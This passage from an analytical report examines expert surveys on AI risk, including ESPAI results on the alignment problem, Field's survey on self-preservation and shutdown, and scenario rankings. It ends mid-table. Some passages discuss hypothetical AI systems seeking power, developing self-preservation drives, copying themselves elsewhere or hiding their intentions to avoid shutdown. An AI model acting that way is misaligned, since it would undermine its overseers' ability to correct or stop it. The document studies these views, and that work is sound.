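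Between 2022 and 2023, as AI risk became a prominent public issue, researchers' views on the importance of the alignment problem moved toward the middle. The share who placed it among the most important problems in the field fell from 21% to 13%, while the share who called it moderately important rose from 24% to 32%. If about 300 people answered the question in 2022, chance alone would rarely produce an eight-point fall. The combined share who gave one of the two negative answers also fell, from 18% to 14%.

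### The gap between importance and present value

The answers about the value of working on the problem are much less favourable. In 2016, 70% of respondents considered the problem at least moderately important, but 63% thought work on it was less valuable, or much less valuable, than work on other problems. AI Impacts nevertheless described the results of that wave as "broad support" for the premises and conclusions of AI safety arguments. Part of its evidence was that a third of researchers considered the problem at least as valuable to work on as others. The 2016 answers are much stronger evidence that Russell had identified a problem than that people should be working on it.

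By 2023, 31% of respondents rated working on alignment today as more valuable than working on other problems, and 30% rated it as less valuable. Grace and colleagues conclude that respondents did not generally consider it more valuable. This is true of all three waves, but the typical answer changed from "less valuable" in 2016 to "as valuable" in 2022 and 2023.

Part of the gap comes from people who reject the argument, since they have little reason to value work on a problem they don't consider real. In 2023 they were at most 14% of respondents, while 30% rated the work as less valuable than work on other problems. The same respondents answered both questions, so at least 16% must have considered the problem important but the work less valuable. The same subtraction gives at least 22% for 2022 and 33% for 2016. The true shares could be higher, because some who dismissed the problem may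 have rated the work as equal to other work.

Some researchers might consider the problem serious but see less value in working on it now because they expect HLMI to be far off, and only the question about value contains the word "today". A researcher who shared the average 2016 forecast, which put HLMI 45 years away, could prefer to leave the problem to people who would be able to study the actual systems. Her work now might apply only to designs that would be abandoned by then.

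The changes between 2022 and 2023 fit this explanation. As the expected date of HLMI moved closer, the share of respondents rating work on the problem today as less valuable than work on other problems fell from 40% to 30%. Answers about the problem's importance and difficulty did not move towards Russell's argument. The share choosing one of the two highest importance ratings fell from 58% to 54%, and the share calling the problem harder than others stayed at 57%.

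Forecast dates for advanced AI explain less of the earlier change. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date barely moved, but the share of respondents who rated alignment work below other problems fell by 23 percentage points, and answers about the problem's importance and difficulty also shifted. Researchers were apparently taking the whole argument more seriously. A long wait also isn't a conclusive reason to postpone the work. If the problem is as hard as most respondents think, solving it could take decades, and people would need the solution before the first dangerous system is built.

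Between 2016 and 2022, researchers' ratings of the alignment problem's difficulty and of the value of working on it both rose. The share who considered the work more valuable than other work went from 8% to 27%. If difficulty were the main influence on ratings of value, those ratings should have fallen. Difficulty may still have put some researchers off, since a researcher with a few years of funding will usually prefer a problem she can make progress on, but this effect was too weak to prevent the overall rise.

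A problem can also be hard in two ways. Mapping every connection in a mouse's brain is hard because it takes an enormous amount of work, although scientists know how to proceed. Other problems are hard because nobody knows what the first useful experiment would be. Only the second kind gives a researcher a strong reason to work on something else, and ESPAI has no question that separates the two. Language models may have moved alignment some way from the second kind toward the first by giving researchers systems whose mistakes they can study. That would also explain why respondents rated the work as more valuable in 2023 than in 2022 but the problem as no easier. The trend alone is therefore not enough to tell whether earlier expected dates for advanced AI or better research opportunities mattered more.

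The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks many of the answers are inconsistent. In *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, he notes that 41% called Russell's problem very important, and objects that "it seems crazy" not to place it among the most important in the field. If a researcher believes that highly capable systems will pursue the wrong goals and gather resources to achieve them, it is hard to think of many problems in computer science that matter more. Mowshowitz also says the gap between the dates for HLMI and full automation of labour "makes no sense".

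A reply on the same page is that a problem with large consequences is important only if "you have a reasonable attack". By this standard, curing ageing was not an important research problem in 1850, because nobody could have made a useful start on it. A researcher who thinks this way can accept everything Russell says and still choose a lower rating.

The reply defends respondents against Mowshowitz's charge but does not explain the gap between their ratings of importance and present value. If respondents had already lowered their importance ratings because they saw no workable approach, the two ratings should be close. The gap suggests that many judged importance mainly by what is at stake and considered the prospects of success only when rating value.

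Mowshowitz also assumes that anyone who calls the problem very important accepts the full argument. But a researcher who gives the argument a 10% chance of being right can reasonably call the problem very important, because so much is at stake, and still reserve the highest rating for problems she is certain exist, such as language models that confidently state falsehoods. Her two answers don't contradict each other. Someone much more convinced by the argument will find her ranking absurd, but they disagree with her about whether the argument is right.

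The answer scales account for much of the remaining gap. Every rating of value requires a comparison with other problems, but only the highest of the five importance ratings does. A researcher who thinks that the central problems of her field, including this one, are all very important should call it "very important" and work on it "as valuable" as other work. In 2023, 13% chose the highest importance rating, close to the 9% who called the work "much more valuable", so the gap largely disappears when both answers involve a comparison.

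The comparison may also set a high bar. Most researchers work on something other than alignment, and they presumably chose their topics because they consider them worthwhile. A researcher who says alignment is as valuable to work on as other problems is therefore rating it highly. ESPAI does not ask the same question about a different problem, such as getting systems to learn from fewer examples, so it is hard to tell whether the 31% who called alignment work more valuable than other work is a high or low share.

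The comparison with other problems cannot fully explain the low ratings either. The question about difficulty makes the same comparison, and 57% of respondents rated alignment harder than other problems. Every wave of the survey also used the same comparison, so it cannot explain why the share who rated work on alignment less valuable than work on other problems fell by half between 2016 and 2023.

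Some respondents may accept the argument only in the abstract. The story of King Midas is persuasive, and a respondent can agree that it "points at" an important problem without believing that anyone will build a system with such crude instructions. She may expect engineers to test each system in simulation, notice harmful side effects such as the dry riverbed, and fix the objective before the system does any damage. She would then think the danger is real but see no reason to treat it as a special research problem, because she expects ordinary engineering to deal with it.

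Answers to another question suggest that this attitude could be common. Grace and colleagues report that 671 respondents in 2023 judged how far people's concerns about future risks from AI are due to misunderstandings of AI research. About 11% answered "almost entirely" and another 44% "to a large extent". Yet more than half of those who read Russell's passage called his problem at least very important. The question about misunderstandings did not mention Russell's argument, however, and respondents may have been thinking of fears about conscious robots, which Russell also sets aside. Respondents were also less confident that future systems will seek power than that they will behave in surprising ways, as the next section describes, so parts of the passage would be easier for them to accept than others.

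More than one of these explanations could be true, and their relative importance has probably changed over time. In 2016 most respondents rated the work as less valuable than work on an ordinary AI problem, which suggests that they thought the problem was remote, saw no way to begin or did not take the argument seriously in practice. In 2023 the most common answer was "as valuable", which needs little explanation beyond the difference between the scales. The explanations still matter for the 30% who rated the work lower.

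An analyst could test these explanations more directly with the anonymised 2023 answers, which AI Impacts has made available. If it matters how far off HLMI seems, respondents who expect it late should rate the work lower than those who expect it soon, even when both groups consider the problem equally important. If difficulty deters people, those who chose "much harder" should rate the work lower than those who chose "as hard".

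### Whether society should prioritise safety research more

The question about AI safety research covers a much larger body of work. The questionnaire defines safety research as any AI-related research that aims primarily to minimise the potential risks of AI systems rather than improve their capabilities. Safety improvements that come automatically from more capable systems do not count, so a team that builds a more accurate medical model is doing capabilities research even if the model prevents some deaths.

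The definition's examples include making machine learning algorithms easier for people to interpret, research on long-term existential risks, formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets a specification) and policy research on how to maximise the public benefits of AI. Respondents then say how much society should prioritise this research compared with now.

| How much should society prioritise AI safety research? | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
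|---|---|---|---|
| Much less | 5% | 2% | 2% |
| Less | 6% | 9% | 6% |
| About the same | 41% | 20% | 22% |
| More | 35% | 35% | 36% |
| Much more | 12% | 33% | 34% |

The share who wanted a higher priority rose from just under half in 2016 to 69% in 2022, 70% in 2023 and, according to Portfolio, 72% in the 2024 wave. The increases since 2022 are too small to mean much. The 2016 figure is 47% if one adds up the percentages in the 2017 paper, 48% in the paper's text and 49% in the slightly different breakdown that AI Impacts published later.

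Nearly all of the rise in support for more safety research came from respondents who chose "much more". Their share almost tripled between 2016 and 2022, while the share choosing "about the same" fell by half. The share choosing "more" stayed at about 35% throughout. The results may understate how far opinion has moved, because respondents compare their preferred level of safety research with the current one. If society was doing more safety research in 2023 than in 2016, a respondent who answered "more" in both years wanted a higher level in 2023.

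Zhang and colleagues asked a similar question in their 2019 survey, and a strong majority of their respondents also wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. The result does not belong in the table because they changed many of the questions they took from ESPAI. But if the two surveys are roughly comparable, much of the rise after 2016 had happened by 2019.

In 2023 the ESPAI team also tested whether the examples in the definition affected the answers. Some respondents saw the original list, and others saw a list with one more example, research on identifying and reducing biases in AI models so that their decisions are fair. The two groups' average answers showed no detectable difference (0.03 standard deviations, *p* = 0.56), so Grace and colleagues combined the groups. This makes it less likely that the high support in 2023 came from adding a popular cause to the list. It does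 not show which kinds of safety research respondents had in mind, because the original list was already very broad.

That breadth is one reason 70% could want more safety research when only 31% considered alignment more valuable to work on than other problems. A respondent may think Russell's problem is a distraction but want far more research on interpretability, because hospitals and banks need to know why a system made a decision. She would answer "less valuable" to the question about alignment and "much more" to the one about safety research. The 70% therefore does not measure support for alignment research, and no ESPAI question covers how much effort society should devote to alignment itself.

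One question also compares alignment with other problems in AI, while the other compares safety research with its current level. Suppose a researcher believes that the field has twenty equally valuable problems, each deserving 5% of its effort, and that four of them, including alignment, count as safety research. She would call alignment "as valuable" as other problems. But she would also think safety research should receive 20% of the field's effort, so if she thought it now received 5%, she would say that society should prioritise it "much more".

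Whether these answers conflict depends on how the respondent reads the question about the value of working on alignment today. If she reads it as being about where the next researcher would do the most good, they do conflict. One more researcher should achieve more on safety problems that receive too little attention than in a crowded area, so she should say that it is more valuable to work on alignment. But the wording also permits her to compare the value of solving each problem, or of all the work on each, and then her answers need not conflict.

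The question about whether society should do more safety research also does not specify whether the money and people would come from capabilities research, other sciences or new funding. Most people will agree that society should do more of something worthwhile when nobody has to give anything up for it. The question about Russell's problem is more demanding in this respect, because a respondent who calls alignment more valuable implies that other work, quite possibly her own, is less so.

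Even so, between 8% and 11% of respondents in each wave wanted safety research to have a lower priority. One possible reason, raised in the discussion accompanying Mowshowitz's post, is that research that does not make anyone safer could still strengthen lobbying for bad policies or help established companies capture their regulators. Others may think the subject already gets more attention than it deserves.

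Researchers can support more safety research without wanting slower AI progress. In the 2024 wave, 72% supported giving safety research a higher priority, but only 34% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Another 34% preferred faster progress.

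## What researchers expect advanced systems to be like

ESPAI respondents have to judge all the claims in Russell's passage together, but the questions that Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) added in 2023 cover some of those claims separately. Between 649 and 667 respondents rated each of the eleven traits for 2043, and 912 answered the question about explanations in 2028.

### Traits of systems in 2043

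The traits concern capabilities, alignment, predictability, trustworthiness, self-direction (how far systems set their own goals) and jailbreaking (how easily users can get a system to ignore its safety rules). Respondents rated each trait as very unlikely (below 10%), unlikely (10–40%), an even chance (40–60%), likely (60–90%) or very likely (above 90%).

| At least some state-of-the-art systems in 2043 will... | Answers in 2023 |
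|---|---|
| find unexpected ways to achieve goals | 82% likely or very likely |
| be able to talk like a human expert on most topics | 81% likely or very likely |
| frequently behave in ways that are surprising to humans | 69% likely or very likely |
| be trustworthy in explaining their actions accurately | median: even chance |
| take actions to attain power | median: below even chance |

The other six traits all had a median of "even chance" or higher. But Grace and colleagues report that no more than 55% of respondents chose "very likely" for any trait, so at least 27% must have rated unexpected methods only "likely".

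A system can find an unexpected way to achieve a goal without doing any harm, such as designing an antenna in a shape that no engineer would have drawn. But an airline's scheduling system, told to reduce late arrivals, might do so by lengthening the published flight times. Only the second example resembles Russell's warning, but a respondent thinking of either would answer "likely". The 82% therefore shows that researchers expect systems to be inventive, which is one condition for Russell's problem, but not that they expect bad results.

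Respondents considered taking actions to attain power the least likely of the eleven traits, and it's the one closest to the step that leads from wrong goals to catastrophe. The median was below "even chance", so at least half of them put the probability under 40%, even though a single system in one laboratory would be enough. If the same people rated all eleven traits, as the nearly equal totals suggest, at least 32% of them expected systems to find unexpected ways to achieve goals but thought it unlikely that any would take actions to attain power.

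These respondents may doubt Russell's point about survival and resources. His point is an example of what researchers call instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals tend to pursue the same sub-goals. A sceptic can reply that developers choose what a system learns and will train it to finish a task within its budget and permissions. An advocate would answer that training rewards success, which extra resources usually make easier.

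Others may have answered "unlikely" because they doubted that such systems would exist by 2043. The average forecast in the same wave gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047. Suppose a respondent thinks there is a 45% chance that systems capable enough for Russell's argument will exist by 2043 and, if so, an 80% chance that some of them would seek power. Her answer should be 36% (0.45 × 0.8), which is "unlikely" on this scale, although she accepts most of what Russell says. This can't be the whole explanation, because a system could try to gain power well before it could outperform people at every task.

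"Power" is also vague. One respondent may think of a coup, while another may think of a trading program that buys up a market because its owner told it to. The trading program would make the statement true, but it wouldn't support the AI risk argument because it is obeying its owner. If many respondents read the item this broadly, even fewer of them expect systems to seek power against people's wishes.

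### Whether users will know a system's reasons

Engineers could correct a system with the wrong goals more easily if they could see why it acts as it does. The question about 2028 concerns "typical" state-of-the-art systems. It defines knowing the "true reasons" for a choice as getting a correct explanation of the system's internal decision-making that humans can understand, whether or not the decision itself is right. For example, a hospital's system might correctly identify a tumour and cite its shape on the scan, when it had actually responded to a mark left by the scanner used for seriously ill patients. The doctors would have a correct diagnosis without knowing the true reason for it.

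In the journal article, Grace and colleagues report that 26% of respondents considered it very unlikely that users would know the true reasons, 35% unlikely, 20% an even chance, 15% likely and 5% very likely. About three in five therefore put the probability below 40%, a clearer majority than for most of the questions about risk. (AI Impacts' results page lists 5% for "very unlikely" too, but this is almost certainly a slip, because the answers would then add up to only 80%.)

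The median answer was "unlikely" for 2028 and "even chance" for a similar trait in 2043, but the difference may not reflect expected progress. The 2028 item is about whether typical systems will explain themselves accurately, while the 2043 item requires only that some do. A respondent who expected no progress could still give a higher answer for 2043, because a few unusually transparent systems would be enough.

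Poor explanations do not by themselves make a system dangerous. A bank that misunderstands why its model refuses a loan may discriminate, even if the model is not trying to escape control. Grace and colleagues mention risks ranging from this kind of injustice to a capable system that hides its pursuit of harm. For the alignment argument, the survey answers mainly weaken the idea that people will notice a system's bad goals by asking it about them.

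### Field's survey of experts

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, put some of the same claims to respondents as short statements and also asked about their knowledge of AI safety. ("P(doom)" is informal shorthand for a person's probability of a catastrophe caused by AI.) He emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses (about 10%). Most of the people he contacted had published at NeurIPS. The others were about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers who had taken part in the ERA:AI fellowship in Cambridge, which funded the survey. Participants needed either one accepted paper or at least a year of postgraduate experience in a machine learning role.

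Field reports that 66.3% of respondents were academics, 16.3% worked in industry, 9.3% were safety researchers and 8.1% did something else. These percentages fit a total of 86 people rather than 111, and the safety researchers' average answers all match multiples of one-seventh after rounding. His results for safety researchers therefore seem to come from only seven or eight people, most of them recruited through one fellowship.

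Respondents rated how well they knew four concepts from the safety literature, on a scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well".

| Concept | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Know a fair amount, or know it well |
|---|---|---|
| The AI alignment problem | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising systems more capable than their supervisors) | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 21% |
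| Coherent extrapolated volition (the proposal that AI pursue what a wiser, better-informed humanity would want) | 77% | 8% |

Field's abstract mistakenly describes the 21% as the share who had heard of instrumental convergence, when it is the share who knew it reasonably well. Another 16% knew "a little". Many respondents were also unfamiliar with terms from machine learning itself. 43% had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, a basic concept in the theory of learning, and 41% had at most heard of Markov random fields, a type of statistical model. A researcher can also know an idea without knowing its name. Although 63% were unfamiliar with the term "instrumental convergence", 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced systems.

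Respondents rated that statement and eight others from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In this survey, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that does better scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

| Statement (shortened) | Agree | Mean, safety researchers | Mean, academics | Mean, industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
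| Some AIs, now or in future, may have welfare that matters | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always just turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
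| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The safety researchers and the academics disagreed much more about whether people can always turn a system off (their average answers were 1.64 points apart) than about whether drives for self-preservation will emerge (0.36 points apart). So few safety researchers answered that the exact figures mean little. Still, many academics seem to accept that a system might have some tendency to preserve itself, yet expect people to keep control of it.

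Their position is reasonable if the tendency is weak or the system depends on a data centre that its operators can disconnect. An advocate of the risk argument would reply that a capable system could copy itself elsewhere or hide its intentions until shutdown was difficult. Shutdown can also fail without resistance, for instance if a city relies on the system for electricity. The word "always" makes Field's statement strong, so those who disagreed with it did not necessarily expect systems to resist.

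At least 20% of respondents must have agreed both that catastrophic risks are overstated and that technical researchers should be concerned about them. These views are compatible, since a researcher who gives catastrophe a 2% chance may think the public debate exaggerates the danger and still want her colleagues to take it seriously. The 77% figure therefore doesn't measure how likely respondents consider a catastrophe, or what they think would cause it.

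### Tools and agents

Field concludes that experts fall into two groups. Those who see AI as a controllable tool tend to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can switch them off, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. They also tend to want AGI sooner. Those who see AI as an uncontrollable agent expect drives for self-preservation to emerge, think technical researchers should be concerned, and prefer a slower pace. Respondents who thought people should never build AGI rated the statement about turning AIs off 1.8 on average, compared with 3.4 among those who wanted AGI soon.

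The two outlooks make sense if some people picture future AI as a better spreadsheet and others picture it as a new species. Only the second group has much reason to worry about AI resisting shutdown. One respondent wrote that language models "are non-agential and have no intrinsic motivations or objectives". If that stayed true of later systems, the risk argument would be much weaker, though misuse would still be dangerous.

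But Field derives the outlooks from correlations between statements, and his diagram of them includes correlations as low as 0.25. Two beliefs with a correlation of 0.25 share only about 6% of their variation, so a person's answer to one is a poor guide to their answer to the other. The same correlations could arise if most people fell between the two outlooks and few held either in full. The average answer to the statement about tools was 3.06, almost exactly the midpoint, which could result from two opposed groups or from a large number of undecided people.

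### Whether unfamiliarity explains the lack of concern

Field also found that respondents who knew least about the safety literature were the least concerned. He suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. If he is right, sceptical answers in larger surveys would be weaker evidence against the argument, because many respondents would be rejecting it without having properly encountered it.

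The connection in his figures is weaker than this conclusion requires. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and agreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Many people who know the argument are evidently not persuaded, since 29% of the respondents who knew the concept well still agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the others.

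The few safety researchers could also have produced most of that correlation. If two groups differ on two measures that are unrelated within each group, the correlation across everyone is roughly *p*(1 − *p*) × *d*₁ × *d*₂, where *p* is the smaller group's share of the sample and *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the gaps between the groups in standard deviations. Safety researchers made up about 8% of the sample, and their average answer on whether risks are overstated was about 1.5 standard deviations below the others'. If they were also two standard deviations ahead in familiarity, which is plausible for people who work on the subject, the formula gives 0.08 × 0.92 × 1.5 × 2, or about 0.22. In that case, Field would have found nearly the same correlation even if familiarity and concern were almost unrelated among everyone else.

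A similar adjustment weakens his most striking comparison. Only 15% of those who knew scalable oversight well (about four of 26) agreed that people can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the others. None of the seven safety researchers can have agreed, since their average answer was 1.29. If all seven knew the concept well, removing them leaves four of 19, or 21%. The gap is still large, but with 19 people it could be due to chance.

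Even a strong correlation would not show that reading the literature makes people concerned. A doctoral student who is already worried about AI may read everything she can find about it. Someone who reads two papers and finds them unconvincing will probably stop, and may never learn what "scalable oversight" means. Both would strengthen the correlation even though reading changed neither person's mind.

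ESPAI has the same difficulty. Respondents said how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. On the direct question about extinction, the median answer was 9% among those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about these impacts and 5% among those who had thought little about them. Grace and colleagues warn that people may think about the subject more because they are concerned.

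One table in the same paper shows a far larger difference, but it is probably wrong. It reports that 71% of the people who had thought a lot gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. If 71% of a group answered above 10%, the group's median must also be above 10%, yet another table gives both groups a median of 5% on this question. The 71% also seems inconsistent with the overall result. At the reported rates, the two groups would include about 1,000 people who answered above 10%. Only about 1,030 of all 2,704 respondents answered 10% or more, so almost none of the 970 respondents outside the two groups could have done so.

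An experiment in Field's survey tested more directly whether reading about AI risk changes respondents' views. Respondents rated the nine statements, read a randomly chosen text and rated the statements again. The texts were Russell's essay, Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an extract from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, and a WIRED article on preventing malicious use of AI, which was the baseline because it doesn't discuss AGI or extinction. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but Field could not establish that the texts had an effect.

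This result is weak evidence against the idea that people are unconcerned merely because nobody has shown them the argument. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text, so the experiment could have detected only large changes. The texts also took less than five minutes to read, and a researcher might need months of reading to change her mind. A better test would follow the same researchers over several years, or randomly assign some of them to a full course on the subject.

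### Gates's interviews and the effect of explaining the argument

In March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed about 100 AI experts, presenting standard arguments for existential risk and inviting them to respond. In an interview, unlike a questionnaire, experts can ask what a term means, raise an objection and hear a reply, but it is also easier for them to agree out of politeness.

Field transcribed 42 of these interviews and used the language model Claude to extract the main objections and counterarguments. He turned the nine most prominent into survey statements, rewording some so that agreement indicates concern. The interviewees' objections included that AGI is too distant to worry about, that current methods will not produce it, that AI systems are tools without goals and that people can switch them off. Field used the interviews to identify objections and did not count how many interviewees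 accepted each argument, so his account gives no rate of agreement to compare with ESPAI.

Gates also reported that machine learning researchers preferred more technical, less philosophical material written for them, usually by others in the field. Field's respondents likewise rated Russell's essay the most convincing of the four texts. In written comments, some readers objected to forecasts that simply extend a line on a graph. Researchers may therefore respond differently to the same argument depending on who presents it and how much it relies on extrapolation.

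Responses to explained arguments and single statements differ most in ESPAI. In 2023, after reading Russell's passage, which includes a claim about survival and resources, 86% of respondents called the problem at least moderately important. A separate part of the questionnaire has a one-line item about attaining power, presented without any argument, and at least half answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". This might seem to suggest that researchers accept the claim once someone explains it.

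Field's experiment gives some reason to doubt this, because people who read an explanation barely changed their answers to the short statements. Differences between the questions probably explain more of the contrast. A researcher can call a problem important without thinking it likely, and only the item about power has a deadline. Field's statement about self-preservation has no deadline and applies only to "sufficiently advanced" systems, and 51% agreed with it before the survey had given them any argument for it.

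## Which named scenarios researchers find worrying

Researchers who doubt that AI systems will seek power can still worry about AI, because many of its possible harms don't depend on machines having their own goals. Respondents in the 2023 ESPAI wave rated each of the eleven scenarios as deserving no concern, a little, substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, and they could add another harm under "other". At most 22 of the roughly 1,345 respondents in this part of the survey said they did not understand a given scenario.

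### The eleven scenarios in order

The table ranks the scenarios by how many respondents chose "extreme concern". The scenario labels come from the journal article by Grace and colleagues, with a few of the longer ones shortened.

| Rank by extreme concern | Scenario | Substantial or extreme concern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI makes it easy to spread false information, e.g. deepfakes | 86% |
| 2 | AI systems manipulate large-scale public opinion trends | 79% |
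| 3 | Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their population | 73% |
| 4 | AI systems worsen economic inequality by disproportionately benefiting certain individuals | 71% |
| 5 | AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools (e.g. engineered viruses) | 73% |
| 6 | Bias in AI systems makes unjust situations worse, e.g. in hiring | 33–71% |
| 7 | A powerful AI system has its goals not set right, causing a catastrophe | 33–71% |
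| 8 | People interact with other humans less because they spend more time with AI systems | 33–71% |
| 9 | Near-full automation of labour leaves most people economically powerless | 47% |
| 10 | AI systems with the wrong goals become very powerful and reduce humans' role in decisions | 33–71% |
| 11 | Near-full automation of labour makes people struggle to find meaning in their lives | 33–71% |

The article gives exact combined shares only for the five scenarios with the highest totals and for the one about economic powerlessness, which it compares with public polls. A bar chart shows the split between "substantial" and "extreme" concern, but without figures. For the remaining scenarios, the table gives ranges. The upper end comes from the lowest total among the top five, and the lower end comes from AI Impacts' report that at least a third of respondents considered every scenario worthy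 of substantial or extreme concern.

In the preprint, Grace and colleagues add that six scenarios were above 50%. Five of these are at the top of the table, so exactly one of the scenarios with a range must also be above 50%. Bias is the most likely candidate because it comes next in extreme concern, but it could be the catastrophe caused by wrongly set goals.

The average respondent considered six or seven of the eleven scenarios worthy of substantial or extreme concern. The shares for all eleven add up to between about 610% and 700%, using the lowest and highest possible values where the exact share is missing. Respondents could rate any number of scenarios highly, and at least 59% must have given both deepfakes and engineered viruses one of the top two ratings.

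Only 115 people used the "other" option, and 75% of them rated the scenario they added as a substantial or extreme concern. That percentage is not comparable with those for the listed scenarios, since people who add a harm are usually worried about it.

None of the top five scenarios requires a machine that outperforms people at everything, and some were already happening in 2023. The scenarios about authoritarian rulers and dangerous groups plainly involve misuse, and deepfakes usually do too. The scenario about public opinion doesn't specify whether a person is directing the manipulation. AI could worsen inequality without anyone misusing it and without malfunctioning.

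Four of the five lowest-ranked scenarios require much more capable systems than existed in 2023, because they involve either near-full automation or an AI system becoming powerful. The exception is people spending less time with each other, which chatbots could already cause. Researchers may have ranked it low because they considered it a milder harm.

The public has similar worries about false information. Grace and colleagues compare their results with two American polls from 2023. In a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll, about 80% of 2,068 registered voters considered misinformation an important concern. In a YouGov poll of 1,000 people, deepfakes were the most common worry, at 85%. The public reached much the same answer without researchers' expertise, so both groups may have been influenced by the same news stories, though researchers may also have ranked false information first because they understand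 the technology.

There is less agreement about jobs. In the Harris poll, 68% were concerned about "mass unemployment", and in the YouGov poll, 50% were concerned about the replacement of jobs. The 47% in ESPAI is lower, but its scenario is more extreme, with most people left economically powerless. In the Harris poll, the third of voters who had tried AI were generally less concerned than the others. AI researchers have far more experience with AI, but they were about as concerned as the voters who had never tried it.

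### Extreme concern and total concern

More researchers are at least substantially concerned about engineered viruses and similar tools (73%) than about inequality (71%), but inequality ranks first if one counts only those who are extremely concerned.

The two measures can differ much more than this. Suppose 25% of researchers consider a scenario extremely concerning, 15% consider it substantially concerning, and everyone else dismisses it, for a total of 40%. Suppose also that 10% consider a less divisive scenario extremely concerning and 50% consider it substantially concerning, for a total of 60%. The divisive scenario would rank higher by extreme concern but lower by total concern.

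A catastrophe caused by wrongly set goals seems likely to divide researchers in this way, because those who accept the argument believe everything is at stake and those who reject it may see nothing to worry about. Ranking by extreme concern should therefore favour this scenario, but it comes only seventh. It ranks somewhere between sixth and eleventh by total concern.

The other scenario about wrong goals, in which people gradually lose their role in decisions, ranks tenth. It shares most of the same premises: AI systems have the wrong goals, become very powerful and take control away from people. The main difference is that this scenario need not end in catastrophe. Researchers who worry about a slow loss of control often argue that it would be just as hard to reverse, but fewer respondents were extremely concerned about it.

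### What a rating of concern measures

The ratings do not separate likelihood from severity, and at least two other considerations can affect a respondent's answer. A harm that is already happening may seem to deserve more concern than one that might arrive in 2050, although both fall within the thirty years. Because the question is about how much concern a scenario "deserves", a researcher may also give a lower rating to a danger that capable people are already working on.

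The answers suggest that respondents did not judge the scenarios by severity or likelihood alone. An engineered virus could kill millions of people, but inequality drew more extreme concern, probably because researchers were surer that AI would make it worse. In the average forecast from the same wave, full automation of labour did not reach an even chance until the next century. Near-full automation would come somewhat earlier, but many respondents must have doubted that it would happen within thirty years. Even so, 47% thought the resulting loss of economic power deserved substantial or extreme concern.

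Two researchers can therefore agree about every probability and still give opposite ratings. Suppose a computer vision specialist and a robotics specialist both see a 95% chance that deepfakes will regularly mislead voters over the next thirty years, and a 4% chance that a powerful system with wrongly set goals will kill ten million people.

The vision specialist judges concern by expected harm. A 4% chance of ten million deaths is 400,000 expected deaths, far worse than anything she expects from deepfakes, so she rates the catastrophe as an extreme concern and deepfakes as a substantial one.

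The roboticist gives deepfakes "extreme concern" and the catastrophe "a little concern" because he thinks about what he is likely to see and what other people are neglecting. He puts the chance of the catastrophe at 4%, expects it to come late in the period if it happens, and knows several people whose job is to prevent it. Deepfakes are already here, and as far as he can tell nobody is stopping them.

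If most of the field reasoned like the roboticist, the catastrophe would rank near the bottom of the list even though everyone accepted a 4% chance of ten million deaths. Its seventh place in ESPAI is therefore compatible with the high importance most respondents gave to Russell's problem, and does not show that researchers reject the premises behind the catastrophe.

Researchers rank a catastrophe caused by AI systems with the wrong goals below hiring bias, which suggests that most of them consider it fairly unlikely within thirty years. If they thought it was more likely than not in that period, it would score highly on both likelihood and severity. The ranking doesn't show whether they doubt that systems will be capable enough, that their goals will be wrong, or that the result will be a catastrophe.

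### A study that collected probabilities of harm

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI risk specialists from 37 countries to give a probability for each level of harm, which separates likelihood from severity.

They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The aim is to remove disagreements caused by misunderstandings without letting the most senior expert decide the result. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 of the experts (79%) completed all of them.

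The study covered 24 risks from an existing classification. Apart from a final question about their greatest concerns, experts rated only the risks on which they said they had relevant knowledge. For each of these, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years:

- negligible: at most minor injuries, or losses below $10,000
- minor: injuries but no deaths, or losses of up to $1 million
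- substantial: 1 to 99 casualties, or losses of up to $100 million
- severe: up to a million deaths, or losses of up to $10 billion
- catastrophic: more than a million deaths, or losses above $100 billion

The scale also describes damage that is harder to count. For democracy, the catastrophic level is a global collapse or permanent authoritarian rule.

The levels are scored from 1 to 5, so each answer has an average severity. For example, if an expert gives a risk 5 points for negligible harm, 20 for minor, 35 for substantial, 25 for severe and 15 for catastrophic, the average is 3.25 and the probability of catastrophe is 15%. Experts answered twice, assuming once that governments and organisations take no additional measures against AI risks, and once that they make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts.

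The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity if nobody takes additional measures. For comparison, the last row shows misalignment, which is outside the top five. The study defines misalignment as AI systems acting in conflict with human goals or values.

| Risk | Average severity | Probability of catastrophe by 2030 (95% interval) | Probability with pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
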